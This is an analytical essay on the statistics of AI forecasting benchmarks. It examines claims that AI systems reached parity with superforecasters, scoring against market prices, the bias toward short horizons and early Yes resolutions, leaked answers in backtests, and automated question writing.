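GPT-5 first took part on August 31, 2025, and was due to appear on the tournament board on October 20, after the 50-day wait. By then, only the 7-day and 30-day dataset questions from its first round had reached their resolution dates, along with the market questions that resolved quickly.

Bastani and colleagues say that about 50 days of forecasts are enough for a reliable estimate. In the analysis behind this, which Dominus describes, the correlation that measures the stability of the market rankings levels off between 0.8 and 0.9, and about 70% of the systems in the top quarter after 50 days stay there. This is enough to place a new system in roughly the right part of the table, but the exact order at the top is still uncertain.

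The preliminary board, which needs only 225 resolved dataset questions, is less stable. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on it. By mid-April only one still did, and Good Judgment called the earlier result noise. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but we would expect a decline like this anyway. Systems that first appear above a threshold are partly there by luck, and they tend to fall as more questions resolve.

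By July, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board. They are not 17 independent pieces of evidence, because the top three came from one company, Torchcast, and all 17 were compared with the same superforecaster score. If the superforecasters were unlucky on their dataset questions in 2024, the comparison favors every later system.

Another measure of reliability comes from *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint by Vaticinus Research, whose authors also develop forecasting systems. It divided the market questions in each of 25 rounds into random halves and ranked the models on each half by Brier score. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.87. This confirms that the scores contain a good deal of real information about the field as a whole, which ranges from old models that weren't shown the market price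 to recent ones that were. The correlation probably overstates how reliably the scores measure skill, though, because a random split puts related questions in both halves. A lucky guess about an election will then improve a model's score in both halves and raise the correlation.

### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several language models. It was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

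The institute based its claim of parity on one-sided bootstrap p-values of 0.41 for Cassi AI, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for a Google DeepMind submission. None is significant, so the institute called the systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it cautioned that extrapolating from them becomes less reliable with time and that the results could change as more questions resolve. It also noted that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, and it considered the results more consistent with AI systems matching superforecasters than with outperforming them.

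Parity also came earlier than the institute had projected. In March, Kučinskas and colleagues extrapolated from the trend that language models would match the superforecasters in May 2027, with an interval from April 2026 to May 2028. When they made that projection, the superforecasters had an adjusted Brier score of 0.086 and the best AI systems had 0.103.

A high p-value from a test with little power doesn't establish that two forecasters are equal. Telling the Future explains that parity means only that the difference is not statistically detectable, which is accurate but much weaker than the everyday sense of the word. How much weaker depends on the smallest gap the test could have detected.

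A rough calculation is possible from the intervals that Dominus gives for the two market scores. They imply standard errors of about 0.0086 for the superforecasters and 0.0089 for Cassi AI. The market score is half of the overall score, so it contributes a standard error of

√(0.0086² + 0.0089²) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.0062

to the difference between the overall scores. Even if the dataset half had no noise at all, a one-sided test would have 80% power only for a gap of at least 2.49 × 0.0062 ≈ 0.015. That is nearly as large as the superforecasters' whole lead in March. Bastani and colleagues had estimated that the best language models improve by 0.016 a year, so the test could easily miss a difference equal to several months of progress.

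The institute would need an equivalence test to show that two forecasters are about equally good. It would choose the largest difference it considers unimportant, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference between the forecasters lies within that margin of zero. The test usually uses a 90% interval.

If the margin were 0.008, or half a year of progress, the test would fail whatever the measured gap. The market questions alone extend the 90% interval about 0.010 on each side of the estimate, so the interval would cross the margin even if the two scores were identical. The July data are compatible with equality and with a moderate lead for either side.

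### Good Judgment's reply

Good Judgment replied later in July with *Not So Fast*. Its main objection is that the institute compared constantly improving AI systems with a single snapshot of human forecasters from July 2024. *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and had little opportunity to update their forecasts.

The AI systems answered different questions, so every comparison depends on the difficulty adjustment. This is a more serious problem than the age of the human forecasts. A score from 2024 still fairly measures how well people forecast in 2024, and Good Judgment gives no evidence that superforecasters have improved since then.

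Good Judgment is only partly right about how the superforecasters worked. Karger and colleagues report that the exercise lasted nine days and that about halfway through, the superforecasters entered a group stage where they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. But each question had only about eight forecasters on average, and as few as three. Good Judgment says it normally assigns at least 16 and lets them update as news arrives. The 2024 score may therefore understate what a larger team could do, and "parity with superforecasters" means parity with the median of a small group at one point in time.

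Good Judgment also objects that some market questions are really dataset questions because a database can answer them. It cites two, which asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. This is a fair criticism of the institute's argument that market questions demand judgment about novel events, but it doesn't affect the precision of the scores.

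AI systems may copy market prices, but copying can't explain Cassi AI's position. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. According to Dominus, an entrant that copied every shown price would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August, and one that copied every due-date price would have scored 72.3. Cassi AI's system scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. The system may still have started from market prices, as the superforecasters did. One of them wrote that the current market price of 36% seemed about right.

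Good Judgment also sees support in a Financial Times test of forecasts for US interest rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, while Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market. But the Federal Reserve normally has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test could have covered only about 14 decisions, many of which depended on the same inflation and employment data.

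The reply gives September 2025 as an example, when the superforecasters were 100% sure of a rate cut and the market was in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was only 0.0064 better than the market's when the cut came. Even if 92% had been exactly the right probability, they would have had that advantage 92% of the time.

Good Judgment also mentions that Metaculus' professionals had beaten the bots by a large margin in every tournament. That lead had already shrunk to 1.3 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points in the summer, with a two-sided p-value of 0.935.

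### Scores against the market price

Dominus, a pseudonymous forum user who published the analysis code, compared the entries with the market instead of the superforecasters. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price after a correction for the number of tests, and none scored significantly better.

The test used the due-date price, which is about ten days newer than the price shown to entrants, although Dominus describes it as a comparison with the shown price. Over 3,175 questions, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the shown price had 0.0843. An entrant that copied the shown price would have an expected score 0.0076 worse than the test's zero line, so some of the 442 may have matched the shown price or even improved on it slightly. In a separate comparison without a significance test, 204 of the 273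 leaderboard entries scored no better than a copier of the shown price.

Large effects are clear in these data. The institute runs its own models on identical questions with and without showing them the price. The models did better with the price in 29 of 30 runs, with a median improvement of almost 16 points on the Brier Index. They typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it, still worse than copying the price.

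Small edges over the market are much harder to establish. Dominus used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep false discoveries to an average of 5% of those reported. With 527 entries, it requires a p-value below 0.0001 to report a single winner. The lowest p-values were 0.004 for Cassi AI and 0.017 for the superforecasters. Dominus sensibly corrected for wins and losses separately. In a single list, the hundreds of clear losses would have relaxed the threshold enough for both Cassi AI and the superforecasters to pass.

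Dominus argues that these two results can also be read without the correction, because other people had named both forecasters before the analysis. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the human benchmark from the beginning, but less convincing for Cassi AI. The institute named Cassi AI's system in July because it topped the same leaderboard, and the August analysis probably reused many of the same resolved questions. The lucky entries in a large field are the most likely to be named, so part of the selection effect remains.

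Before the correction, 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market. If none of them had a real edge, chance alone would put about two significantly ahead of it, and Dominus found two.

In a preprint, Vaticinus Research reached a similar conclusion about language models with a different measure. It first predicted outcomes from the market price alone, then added a model's forecast and measured how much the average log score improved. For the language models in its 25 rounds, the improvement was only about 0.001 after a correction for small samples, and it didn't grow between 2024 and 2026. For the superforecasters, it was about 0.09. Systems that do their own research did slightly better than plain language models, but Vaticinus Research considers that result fragile.

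Models and people differ sharply, but the human figure comes from 23 superforecasters answering 56 market questions in one round in 2024. The same few surprising outcomes could have helped all 23, so adding more forecasters would not make up for the small number of questions.

### How firm the human benchmark is

The following is rough arithmetic, but it shows how little the human benchmark can support. The superforecasters' average score against the due-date price is −0.0173, with a 95% interval from −0.0354 to −0.0016. The interval barely excludes zero. It would include zero if the distance from the average to the upper limit grew by 10%, from 0.0157 to 0.0173. This would happen if the 57 questions were worth only

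57 ÷ (0.0173 ÷ 0.0157)² ≈ 47

independent ones.

Slight clustering is enough for that. If the questions fell into 19 groups of three, a within-cluster correlation of about 0.11 would be sufficient, as would an average correlation of 0.004 over all pairs of questions. The superforecasters made these forecasts less than four months before a US presidential election, so some clusters of this size are likely.

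The superforecasters' lead over the price they were shown looks more secure than their lead over the due-date price. If the shown price scored worse than the due-date price by the usual 0.0076 on their questions too, they led it by about 0.025. Clustering would then have to cut the effective number of questions from 57 to about 23 before the interval included zero. But the superforecasters could look up newer prices during the exercise, so the fairest comparison probably lies between these two.

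Separating Cassi AI from the superforecasters would take far more data. Their market scores of −0.0220 and −0.0173 differ by 0.0047. The superforecasters' interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.065 per question. If Cassi AI's is the same and the two answer separate sets of independent questions, a two-sided test with 80% power needs

7.85 × (0.065² + 0.065²) ÷ 0.0047² ≈ 3,000

questions for each. For the superforecasters, that would be more than 50 rounds like the one in 2024. The calculation also assumes that the true gap equals the measured one, which is itself very uncertain.

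The new superforecaster round planned for autumn 2026 could give a much better comparison if people and AI systems answer the same questions, because it would no longer need the difficulty adjustment. Until its results are available, the human benchmark remains the one from 2024. A new round of the same size would still be too small to detect small gaps. If the two sides' scores against the market had a correlation of 0.5 and all 90 market questions resolved, the smallest detectable difference would be about 0.019, four times the current gap between Cassi AI and the superforecasters.

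## How the need for quick answers shapes the question set

A benchmark that issues 100 questions a month will have about 1,100 results after a year if the questions resolve in 30 days, 900 if they take three months, 600 if they take six months, and none if they take a year. Organisers can't easily wait for the slower results, because the systems they are testing soon become outdated. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the leading model changes about every seven weeks. At that rate, the lead will change about seven times before a one-year question resolves.

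From the second year on, one-year questions also produce 100 results a month, but those results are for systems that are a year old. Detecting a steady 10-point gap at even odds takes 785 independent questions in a two-sided test. At 100 questions a month, two new systems would reach that total after about nine months with 30-day questions and about twenty months with one-year questions. Even in nine months, the lead would have changed five times. Organisers therefore have a strong reason to prefer questions that resolve quickly. This preference affects which subjects they ask about, how uncertain the outcomes are and sometimes which forecaster appears to be winning.

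### Horizons in practice

In its first bot tournament, which opened on July 8, 2024, Metaculus asked more than 300 questions that all had to resolve by early October. The longest possible horizon was therefore about three months, and it was much shorter for questions asked late in the quarter. Metaculus took some questions from its new ones that were already due to resolve within the quarter, altered some existing questions so that they would resolve in time, and wrote the rest for the bots.

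ForecastBench also includes questions about longer periods, with dataset questions at horizons of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, and one, three, five and ten years. But short-horizon results arrive first and keep accumulating while the long-horizon ones are pending. The table shows how a system's dataset results would be distributed if it entered every fortnightly round and every question had all eight horizons.

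| Time since the system's first round | 7 days | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days | 1 year | 3 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 67% | 33% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 41% | 34% | 22% | 3% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 year | 31% | 28% | 24% | 16% | 1% | 0 |
| 2 years | 24% | 24% | 21% | 19% | 13% | 0 |

Even after a year, three fifths of a system's dataset results come from the two shortest horizons. Good Judgment complained in April 2026 that the resolved questions were skewed towards the shortest horizons, and the benchmark's schedule confirms this.

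The three-year forecasts from the July 2024 round resolve in July 2027. When Karger and colleagues presented the benchmark in 2025, they had a grant to maintain it until at least mid-2027. The five-year and ten-year forecasts from that round resolve in 2029 and 2034, so scoring them depends on continued funding.

Several newer benchmarks use only questions about the near future. *FutureX* (2025) introduced a benchmark for AI agents that draws its questions from 195 websites and records each agent's forecast several days before the outcome is due. Its first published ranking covered two weeks. By March 2026 it had a weekly schedule with submissions on Wednesdays, according to *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026). FutureBench, which the company Together AI describes on its website, generates questions from news articles, with answers expected after seven days.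 The daily benchmark in *FutureWorld* (2026) has the shortest horizon, with up to 50 questions a day and answers expected the following day.

Prophet Arena takes 20 events a day from the prediction market Kalshi and asks for several forecasts on each. It schedules each forecast after the first halfway between the previous one and the closing time. For an event 64 days away, the forecasts would come 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days before closing, then 12 and 6 hours before. Only three of these nine are more than two weeks ahead, and four fall within the last two days. The schedule is useful for studying how forecasts improve as an event approaches, but an average over all the forecasts would mostly reflect the final days.

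Quick resolution also favours some subjects over others. Of the 1,367 events in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, 76% were about sports, 8% about entertainment and 7% about politics. This mix mostly reflects what Kalshi offers, but sports questions also tend to resolve faster, since a match ends within hours while a war or a change in the law can take years. The evaluation included only events that had resolved by October 11, 2025, which excluded slower ones. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* reports that its main patterns remained after the events were reweighted to balance the subjects. Reweighting can correct for the large share of sports events, but the results still leave out political questions that had not resolved by the cutoff.

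### When only the Yes answers are in

Many forecasting questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. These questions can resolve Yes on any day before the deadline but No only once it passes. If a leaderboard counts each question as soon as it resolves, the early results will contain too many Yes outcomes and will favour forecasters who give high probabilities.

Metaculus illustrates this with an imaginary tournament of 100 questions, each asking whether some event will occur within ten years. Each event has a 20% chance of happening, spread evenly over the decade. One forecaster correctly says 20% every time, and an overly optimistic one says 50%. On average, two events happen each year, which gives the following Brier scores:

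| Time | Resolved questions | Always 20% | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 2 Yes | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| After 9 years | 18 Yes | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| After 10 years | 20 Yes, 80 No | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The worse forecaster leads for almost the whole decade, until 80 questions resolve No on the last day and reverse the order. A forecaster who always said 99% would look even better before then, with a score of 0.0001, but would end with a score of 0.78.

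Asking more questions would not remove this bias. With 10,000 questions, the optimist would have the same lead after a year, based on about 200 results. A paired significance test would make the lead look certain, because the optimist gains exactly 0.39 on every Yes and the score differences therefore have no spread.

Early scoring also removes the incentive for honest forecasts that the Brier and log scores are supposed to provide. If only resolved questions count, a forecaster's best answer is the probability of a Yes *given that the question has resolved by the time of scoring*. In the example, that probability is 100% whenever scoring happens before the final deadline.

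Metaculus addresses this by leaving a question out of the comparison until its scheduled resolution date, even if the answer is known earlier, so that Yes and No outcomes for the same deadline enter together. It used this rule in its September 2024 analysis, although the public leaderboard at the time still counted questions that had resolved early. In a quarterly tournament, the rule delays a result by at most three months. For the ten-year questions, it would delay the leaderboard by a decade, which is another reason to ask questions that resolve soon.

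ForecastBench's dataset questions don't have this problem because each resolves on a fixed date, whatever the outcome, but its market questions can. For example, the question of whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030 can resolve before the deadline only if someone lands there. Only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had resolved by August 2026. If many of the other 33 ask whether something will happen by a later date, the 57 have a higher share of Yes outcomes than the full set eventually will.

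The superforecasters and the market face the same selection, so it affects their comparison only where they disagree, and there it favours whichever gave the higher probability. If the market said 20% and the superforecasters said 15%, an early Yes would make their score on that question 0.0825 worse than the market's. Averaged over 57 questions, that is about 0.0014, or one twelfth of their measured lead of 0.0173. A few questions like this would not overturn the lead, but they could change it noticeably in either direction.

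### Questions that give away the answer

In tests on past events, the same selection can reveal the answer to the forecaster. Paleka and colleagues give the example of asking "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" as if it were 2021. She would have turned 100 in 2026. A forecaster who knows that the test is in 2025 and includes only resolved questions can work out that the answer is No.

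More commonly, a question can only have resolved early as a Yes. Halawi and colleagues built a test set from questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, including one on whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. Its inclusion reveals that the answer is Yes, since a No could not have been confirmed before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in this set had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. The share was at least 10% in another set, by Tao and colleagues.

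These shares are large compared with the differences between good forecasters. Suppose an ordinary forecast on such a question has a Brier score of 0.20, and a system that spots the clue scores zero. The system's average would improve by 0.0076 if 3.8% of the questions were of this kind, and by 0.02 if 10% were. Even the smaller improvement exceeds the 0.006 gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini in FutureSearch's test.

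Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the tester could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the test. The advice is sound, but it removes most questions with distant deadlines, which shortens the set's horizons further.

Nobody knows in advance which questions in a live benchmark will resolve early, so being asked a question gives no clue to its answer. Announcing when the scores will be calculated can provide one. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* computed its main results on whichever questions in each pool had resolved. If such a pool included a question about whether something would happen by the end of the year, and the scores were due in a week, a developer could safely answer 100%, because the forecast would count only if the event had happened. FutureX gives each event its own resolution date, which should keep such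 cases rare.

### Near-certain questions

Moving a question's deadline closer makes it easier to answer as well as quicker to resolve. If an event has a 50% chance of happening within a year, and the same chance of happening each day until it does, its chance of happening is 16% within 90 days, 5.5% within 30 days, 1.3% within a week, and 0.2% within a day. A question whose deadline Metaculus moved into the current quarter could therefore go from uncertain to a near-certain No. One example question in *FutureWorld*'s daily benchmark was whether Donald Trump would visit North Korea by April 30. Because the answer was expected the next day, anyone who had read the news could give a probability close to zero.

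About half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within 5 points of 0% or 100%, according to Dominus. Short deadlines probably explain only part of this. Prices also tend to move towards 0% or 100% as a question nears its end, so a sample of resolved questions will include many that were almost settled when forecasters answered them.

If market prices are well calibrated, meaning that events priced at 20% happen 20% of the time, a question priced at *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). The market's score therefore indicates how uncertain the questions were. ForecastBench's market score of 0.077 corresponds to pricing every question at about 8% or 92%, and Prophet Arena's 0.187 to about 25% or 75%. Questions can be uncertain even when they resolve quickly. Prophet Arena's forecasts concentrate on the last days, but its questions are mostly about sport, and the result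 of a football match tomorrow is much less certain than whether a presidential visit will happen tomorrow.

Near-certain questions carry some information if forecasters disagree about how unlikely an event is. When a truthful forecaster says 1% and the market says 3%, the forecaster's edge is only 0.0004, but there is very little luck involved either. The difficulty is that a simple average mixes this tiny edge with the much larger noise from open questions. Consider a benchmark in which half the questions are of this kind and half have even odds and a 10-point gap. The average edge is 0.0052 and the average variance is 0.0050, so 80% power in a one-sided test requires

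6.18 × 0.0050 ÷ 0.0052² ≈ 1,140 questions,

compared with about 620 if all of them had even odds and a 10-point gap. A thousand questions from the mixed set are worth about 540 of the open ones. If both forecasters simply copy the market price on the near-certain half, the thousand are worth only 500.

Checking confident forecasts also requires many results. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tested a forecasting model called DeepForecaster on 126 Polymarket questions. The best version gave more than 90% confidence to 26 of its answers, and all 26 were right. If each answer had a 95% chance of being right, all 26 would still be right about a quarter of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish a forecaster who is right 95% of the time in such cases from one who is right 99% of the time, a difference that would matter a great deal to someone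 insuring against a rare disaster.

Other quick questions, such as whether a share price will be higher next week, are so close to an even bet that forecasters rarely have a good reason to disagree. The most useful quick questions concern events with a fixed date and an uncertain outcome that research can help predict, such as elections, court rulings and economic data releases.

### Whether short-range skill carries over

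A benchmark built on questions that resolve quickly can be a good measure of long-range forecasting skill if the same forecasters do well at both. Metaculus acknowledged in 2024 that its method didn't address whether the best forecasters on one-year questions should be trusted on 100-year questions. It's also unclear from the available data whether skill carries over across much shorter periods.

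The most detailed data on human forecasts come from PredictionBook and Metaculus. The pseudonymous writer niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, analysed about 44,000 forecasts from the first site and 48,000 from the second, made between a day and ten years before the outcome. Niplav compared accuracy with the time to resolution in three ways:

- *Between forecasts*, treating each one separately, there was almost no relationship. The correlation between time to resolution and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook.
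- *Between questions*, those that took longer to resolve had slightly better scores, with correlations of −0.01 and −0.05. The first of these could easily be chance.
- *Within questions*, later forecasts were generally more accurate than earlier ones on the same question.

The third comparison holds the question fixed and shows that, as expected, forecasts improve as news arrives. The first two comparisons mix this effect with differences between questions. People may ask about the distant future mainly when the answer seems fairly clear, as with whether a small party will win a national election within ten years.

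PredictionBook's scores fit that explanation. Forecasts made less than a year ahead had an average Brier score of 0.162, and those made more than five years ahead had a better one, 0.140. But the long-range forecasts were closer to 0% or 100%. If all the forecasts had been perfectly calibrated, the expected scores would have been 0.138 for the short-range group and 0.118 for the long-range group. Both groups therefore fell short of perfect calibration by about the same amount (0.024 and 0.022), and nearly all of the apparent improvement comes from the long-range questions being more lopsided.

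The analysis by niplav measured a question's range by the days until it actually resolved, not until it was due to resolve. A ten-year question that resolved Yes after three months therefore counts as a three-month question. Such surprises make the short-range group look harder than it was, and the long-range group easier by comparison.

Niplav also tried to estimate how far ahead people can forecast before they do no better than chance. For the PredictionBook forecasts taken separately, one type of curve gave 18 years and another gave 75 days. Within questions, the average estimate from the first type of curve was more than 10²⁰ years, far longer than the age of the universe. Niplav treats the estimates as ambiguous. Because so few forecasts extend more than a few years ahead, the result depends almost entirely on the choice of curve.

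None of these comparisons follows the same forecasters from short-term questions to long-term ones. They measure average accuracy at each time horizon, but benchmark designers need to know whether the ranking of forecasters stays the same. That ranking could stay the same even if everyone became less accurate at longer horizons, and it could change completely even if average accuracy didn't.

A tournament on long-term risks offers a little evidence about forecasts made several years ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject experts made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, the institute could score 38 near-term questions. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members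 of the public.

The superforecasters' reputation comes from earlier tournaments, so their lead over the public suggests that some of their skill carries over to forecasts of up to three years. But the experts had no such reputation and did just as well. Thirty-eight questions are too few to show that the two groups were equally accurate. If the score difference had a standard deviation of 0.10 per question, the smallest detectable difference would be 0.045, which is larger than most of the gaps discussed so far. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated improvements in climate technology, so the questions within each subject probably provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions would.

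*LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared several language models with Kalshi's prices at different times before events resolved. Far in advance, several leading models had better Brier scores than the market. In the last hours before resolution, the market was clearly more accurate, because traders reacted to breaking news faster than the models. Prophet Arena therefore excludes forecasts made less than three hours before an event resolves.

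How an AI system compares with the market thus depends partly on which horizons the benchmark chooses. Over all the forecasts that counted, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a margin of error of about 0.006. More early forecasts would probably have favoured GPT-5, and more late ones the market.

However, this is weak evidence that AI is especially good at long-range forecasting. "Far in advance" on Kalshi usually means days or weeks, and a newly opened market may have few traders and an inaccurate price. The models also received that price along with a news summary, so they only had to improve on it. The set of events also differs with time to resolution, since a match that Kalshi lists two days before kick-off can't have a forecast from a month earlier.

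*LLM-as-a-Prophet* also cites two earlier studies in which language models became less accurate over time, even when they could retrieve news. Those studies concern how long after the end of a model's training data an event occurs, which is separate from the forecast's horizon (the time from forecast to event). For example, a model with two-year-old training data may do badly on a question about tomorrow, even though the horizon is short.

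ForecastBench is well suited to separating the two, because each system answers the same dataset questions at several horizons on the same day. The institute could compare the ranking of all the systems on their 30-day results with the ranking on their one-year results. The two rankings should use separate questions, because the 30-day and one-year outcomes of one series overlap, with a correlation of about 0.19 for a share price that moves at random. Luck also lowers the agreement between rankings, so the institute would need to know how well two rankings based on different questions at the same horizon agree. If their correlation were only 0.6, a correlation of 0.6 between the horizons would mean that the same systems were best at both.

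### The case for short questions

Questions that resolve quickly let an organiser test forecasters in more separate periods, so a single shock affects fewer of the results. A simple count of results does not show this statistical advantage. The table shows the effective number of questions for a benchmark that asks 1,000 questions over two years in non-overlapping batches. It assumes an average correlation of 0.01 between score differences in the same batch and none between batches.

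| Length of the questions | Batches in two years | Effective number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 167 |
| 6 months | 4 | 287 |
| 3 months | 8 | 446 |
| 1 month | 24 | 711 |

With one-month questions, the benchmark has more than four times as much evidence as with the same number of one-year questions. The true advantage is smaller because a recession or a pandemic lasts longer than a month and would link neighbouring batches. For daily questions, the assumption that batches are independent would be hard to defend, since many of today's news stories will still be running tomorrow. Shorter questions still clearly provide more evidence, and having more separate periods also limits the rewards for gambling on a shared cause.

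Developers also learn faster from questions that resolve quickly. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) describes the wait of days or weeks for outcomes as the main constraint that live benchmarks place on improving a system. It proposes replaying past events with the information available at the time instead, which brings back the risk of leaked answers. Developers who keep using live questions can correct a mistake within weeks if the questions resolve quickly, but may repeat it for a year if they don't.

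Frequent rounds also make a missed submission less harmful. One version of the model in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* has no ForecastBench score because of a missed submission. With a round every two weeks and a 7-day horizon, a developer who misses one round can still get a score within a month. If rounds were annual, the model would probably be obsolete before its first result.

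These advantages support using short questions to compare systems on short-range forecasting, which is useful to anyone who trades, plans deliveries or prepares for next month's weather. But no number of 30-day results can show how well the ranking holds at ten years, so these advantages don't help someone choosing a system to forecast the next decade.

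## Ways to get more evidence, and what each costs

Organisers can also collect evidence faster by having software write thousands of questions, by scoring forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, or by testing systems on past events. Testing in several separate periods limits the influence of any one shock. Some statistical tests stay valid even if people check the leaderboard every day.

### Letting software write the questions

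Resolving forecasting questions by hand is slow. An expert who checked 100 resolutions for Bosse and colleagues at FutureSearch needed 13 minutes per question, even with help from AI. At that rate, the company's 1,499 questions would have taken about 325 hours. Its pipeline instead uses language models with web access for most of the work:

1. It starts from 2,500 texts ("seeds"). Of these, 2,000 are news articles and 500 are explanations of revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500 share index.
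2. A model researches each seed and proposes up to seven rough questions, which produced 14,073 drafts.
3. Another model gives each draft exact resolution criteria.
4. Further models rate the drafts. A question survives only with the top rating for quality, for clarity and for how easily a model will be able to resolve it.
5. Software groups questions with similar texts, and a model removes the duplicates.

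About one in nine draft questions was kept. The questions were due to resolve between October 15 and December 31, 2025. In January 2026, three copies of Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and Claude Opus 4.5 also assessed the 131 questions where they disagreed.

Outside forecasters rated a sample of 149 questions. They accepted 75%, and rejected 17% as trivial or uninteresting and 8% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. Bosse and colleagues estimate from the expert's 100 questions that 3.9% of the full set should be cancelled, and say this compares well with a rate of about 8% on Metaculus. But their 95% interval runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so 100 questions are too few to show that the pipeline does better than Metaculus.

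On the same 100 questions, the automatic resolver gave two wrong answers and failed to cancel two questions. Wrong answers do the most damage when events are unlikely. Suppose an event has a 5% chance, and one forecaster says 5% while another says 10%. The first has an edge of 0.0025. If the resolver records the wrong answer 2% of the time, the event will appear to happen 6.8% of the time, and the edge falls to 0.0007. Detecting it then takes more than ten times as many questions.

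The questions separated the models, and larger models beat smaller ones from the same family. However, the forecasts of the winner, Gemini 3 Pro, weren't live. The model came out near the end of 2025, so it used research that GPT-5 had done in October, and its instructions gave a false date. It also helped to resolve the questions. If 2% of the questions had the wrong answer recorded, and Gemini had given that answer 70% where GPT-5 gave it 30%, these errors alone would have given Gemini an advantage of 0.008, about half of its lead.

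The evidence that breaking questions into smaller ones improves forecasts is weaker than Bosse and colleagues claim. They call the improvement significant, but it held in only 94.4% of random redraws of the questions, which just misses the 5% level even in a one-sided test. The research on the smaller questions was also done two days later, so it could include newer information.

Questions can still share causes after duplicates are removed. Bosse and colleagues sorted their questions into 12 topics, including Gaza war diplomacy, which had 121 questions. GPT-5.2 compared 15 random pairs from each topic, found no duplicates, and rated 70% of the pairs as completely different. But one Gaza question asked whether at least ten hostages would be released under an agreement, and another asked whether a certain number of aid trucks would get through in December. These aren't duplicates, but a ceasefire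 makes a Yes more likely for both.

The sample is also too small to rule out duplicates. The largest topic has 337 questions, which form more than 56,000 pairs. If one pair in 1,000 were duplicates, that topic would have about 57 duplicate pairs, and a sample of 15 pairs would almost certainly miss them all.

Even a tiny correlation matters in groups this large. If score differences within a topic had an average correlation of 0.01 and the topics were independent of one another, the 1,499 questions would provide about as much evidence as 540 independent ones. GPT-5's lead over GPT-5 Mini would fall from 2.4 standard errors to 1.4 and no longer be significant. Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 would probably remain significant.

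Automation therefore solves the problem of writing and resolving questions, but most of the gain disappears if the questions all concern the same few weeks of news. The news articles in this set covered only about two weeks. A pipeline that wrote 125 questions a month for a year would produce the same number of questions, and their outcomes would share fewer causes, but the organisers would have to wait longer for the results.

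### Scoring against the market price

An organiser can score a forecast immediately by comparing it with the market price. ForecastBench originally did this for market questions that had not yet resolved, as Paleka and colleagues note in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. The formula for the score difference stays the same, with the price *m* in place of the outcome:

(*b*² − *p*²) − 2*m*(*b* − *p*).

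Scoring forecasts against a market price instead of the outcome removes most of the luck. For an event with even odds, the outcome is always 50 percentage points from the true probability. If the price is typically only 5 points away, the noise in each score difference is a tenth as large, and the comparison needs only a hundredth as many questions.

Scoring two forecasters against the market price is fair only if the market's errors are unrelated to the difference between their forecasts. Suppose the market price is 60%, the true probability is 70%, and one forecaster gives 70% while the other copies the market. The accurate forecaster wins by 0.01 on average when both are scored on outcomes. When they are scored against the price, the copier gets a perfect score and wins by 0.01. Adding more questions would only make this wrong ranking look more certain.

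ForecastBench entrants who are shown the market price can easily copy it. Paleka and colleagues propose measuring how much a system improves on the crowd instead. ForecastBench's current market score does this, but it again requires waiting for outcomes.

Scoring against today's market price is a quick way to rank weak models that can't see the price, because their forecasts are often far from any sensible probability. But it can't show whether a system is better than the market. Scoring against a later price would be a compromise. If the market moves from 60% to 70% over the next month, a system that forecast 70% at the start gets credit before the event is decided.

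### Checking forecasts for contradictions

If a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election, we can tell before the election that it must be wrong about at least one of them. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether models that contradict themselves less also forecast better.

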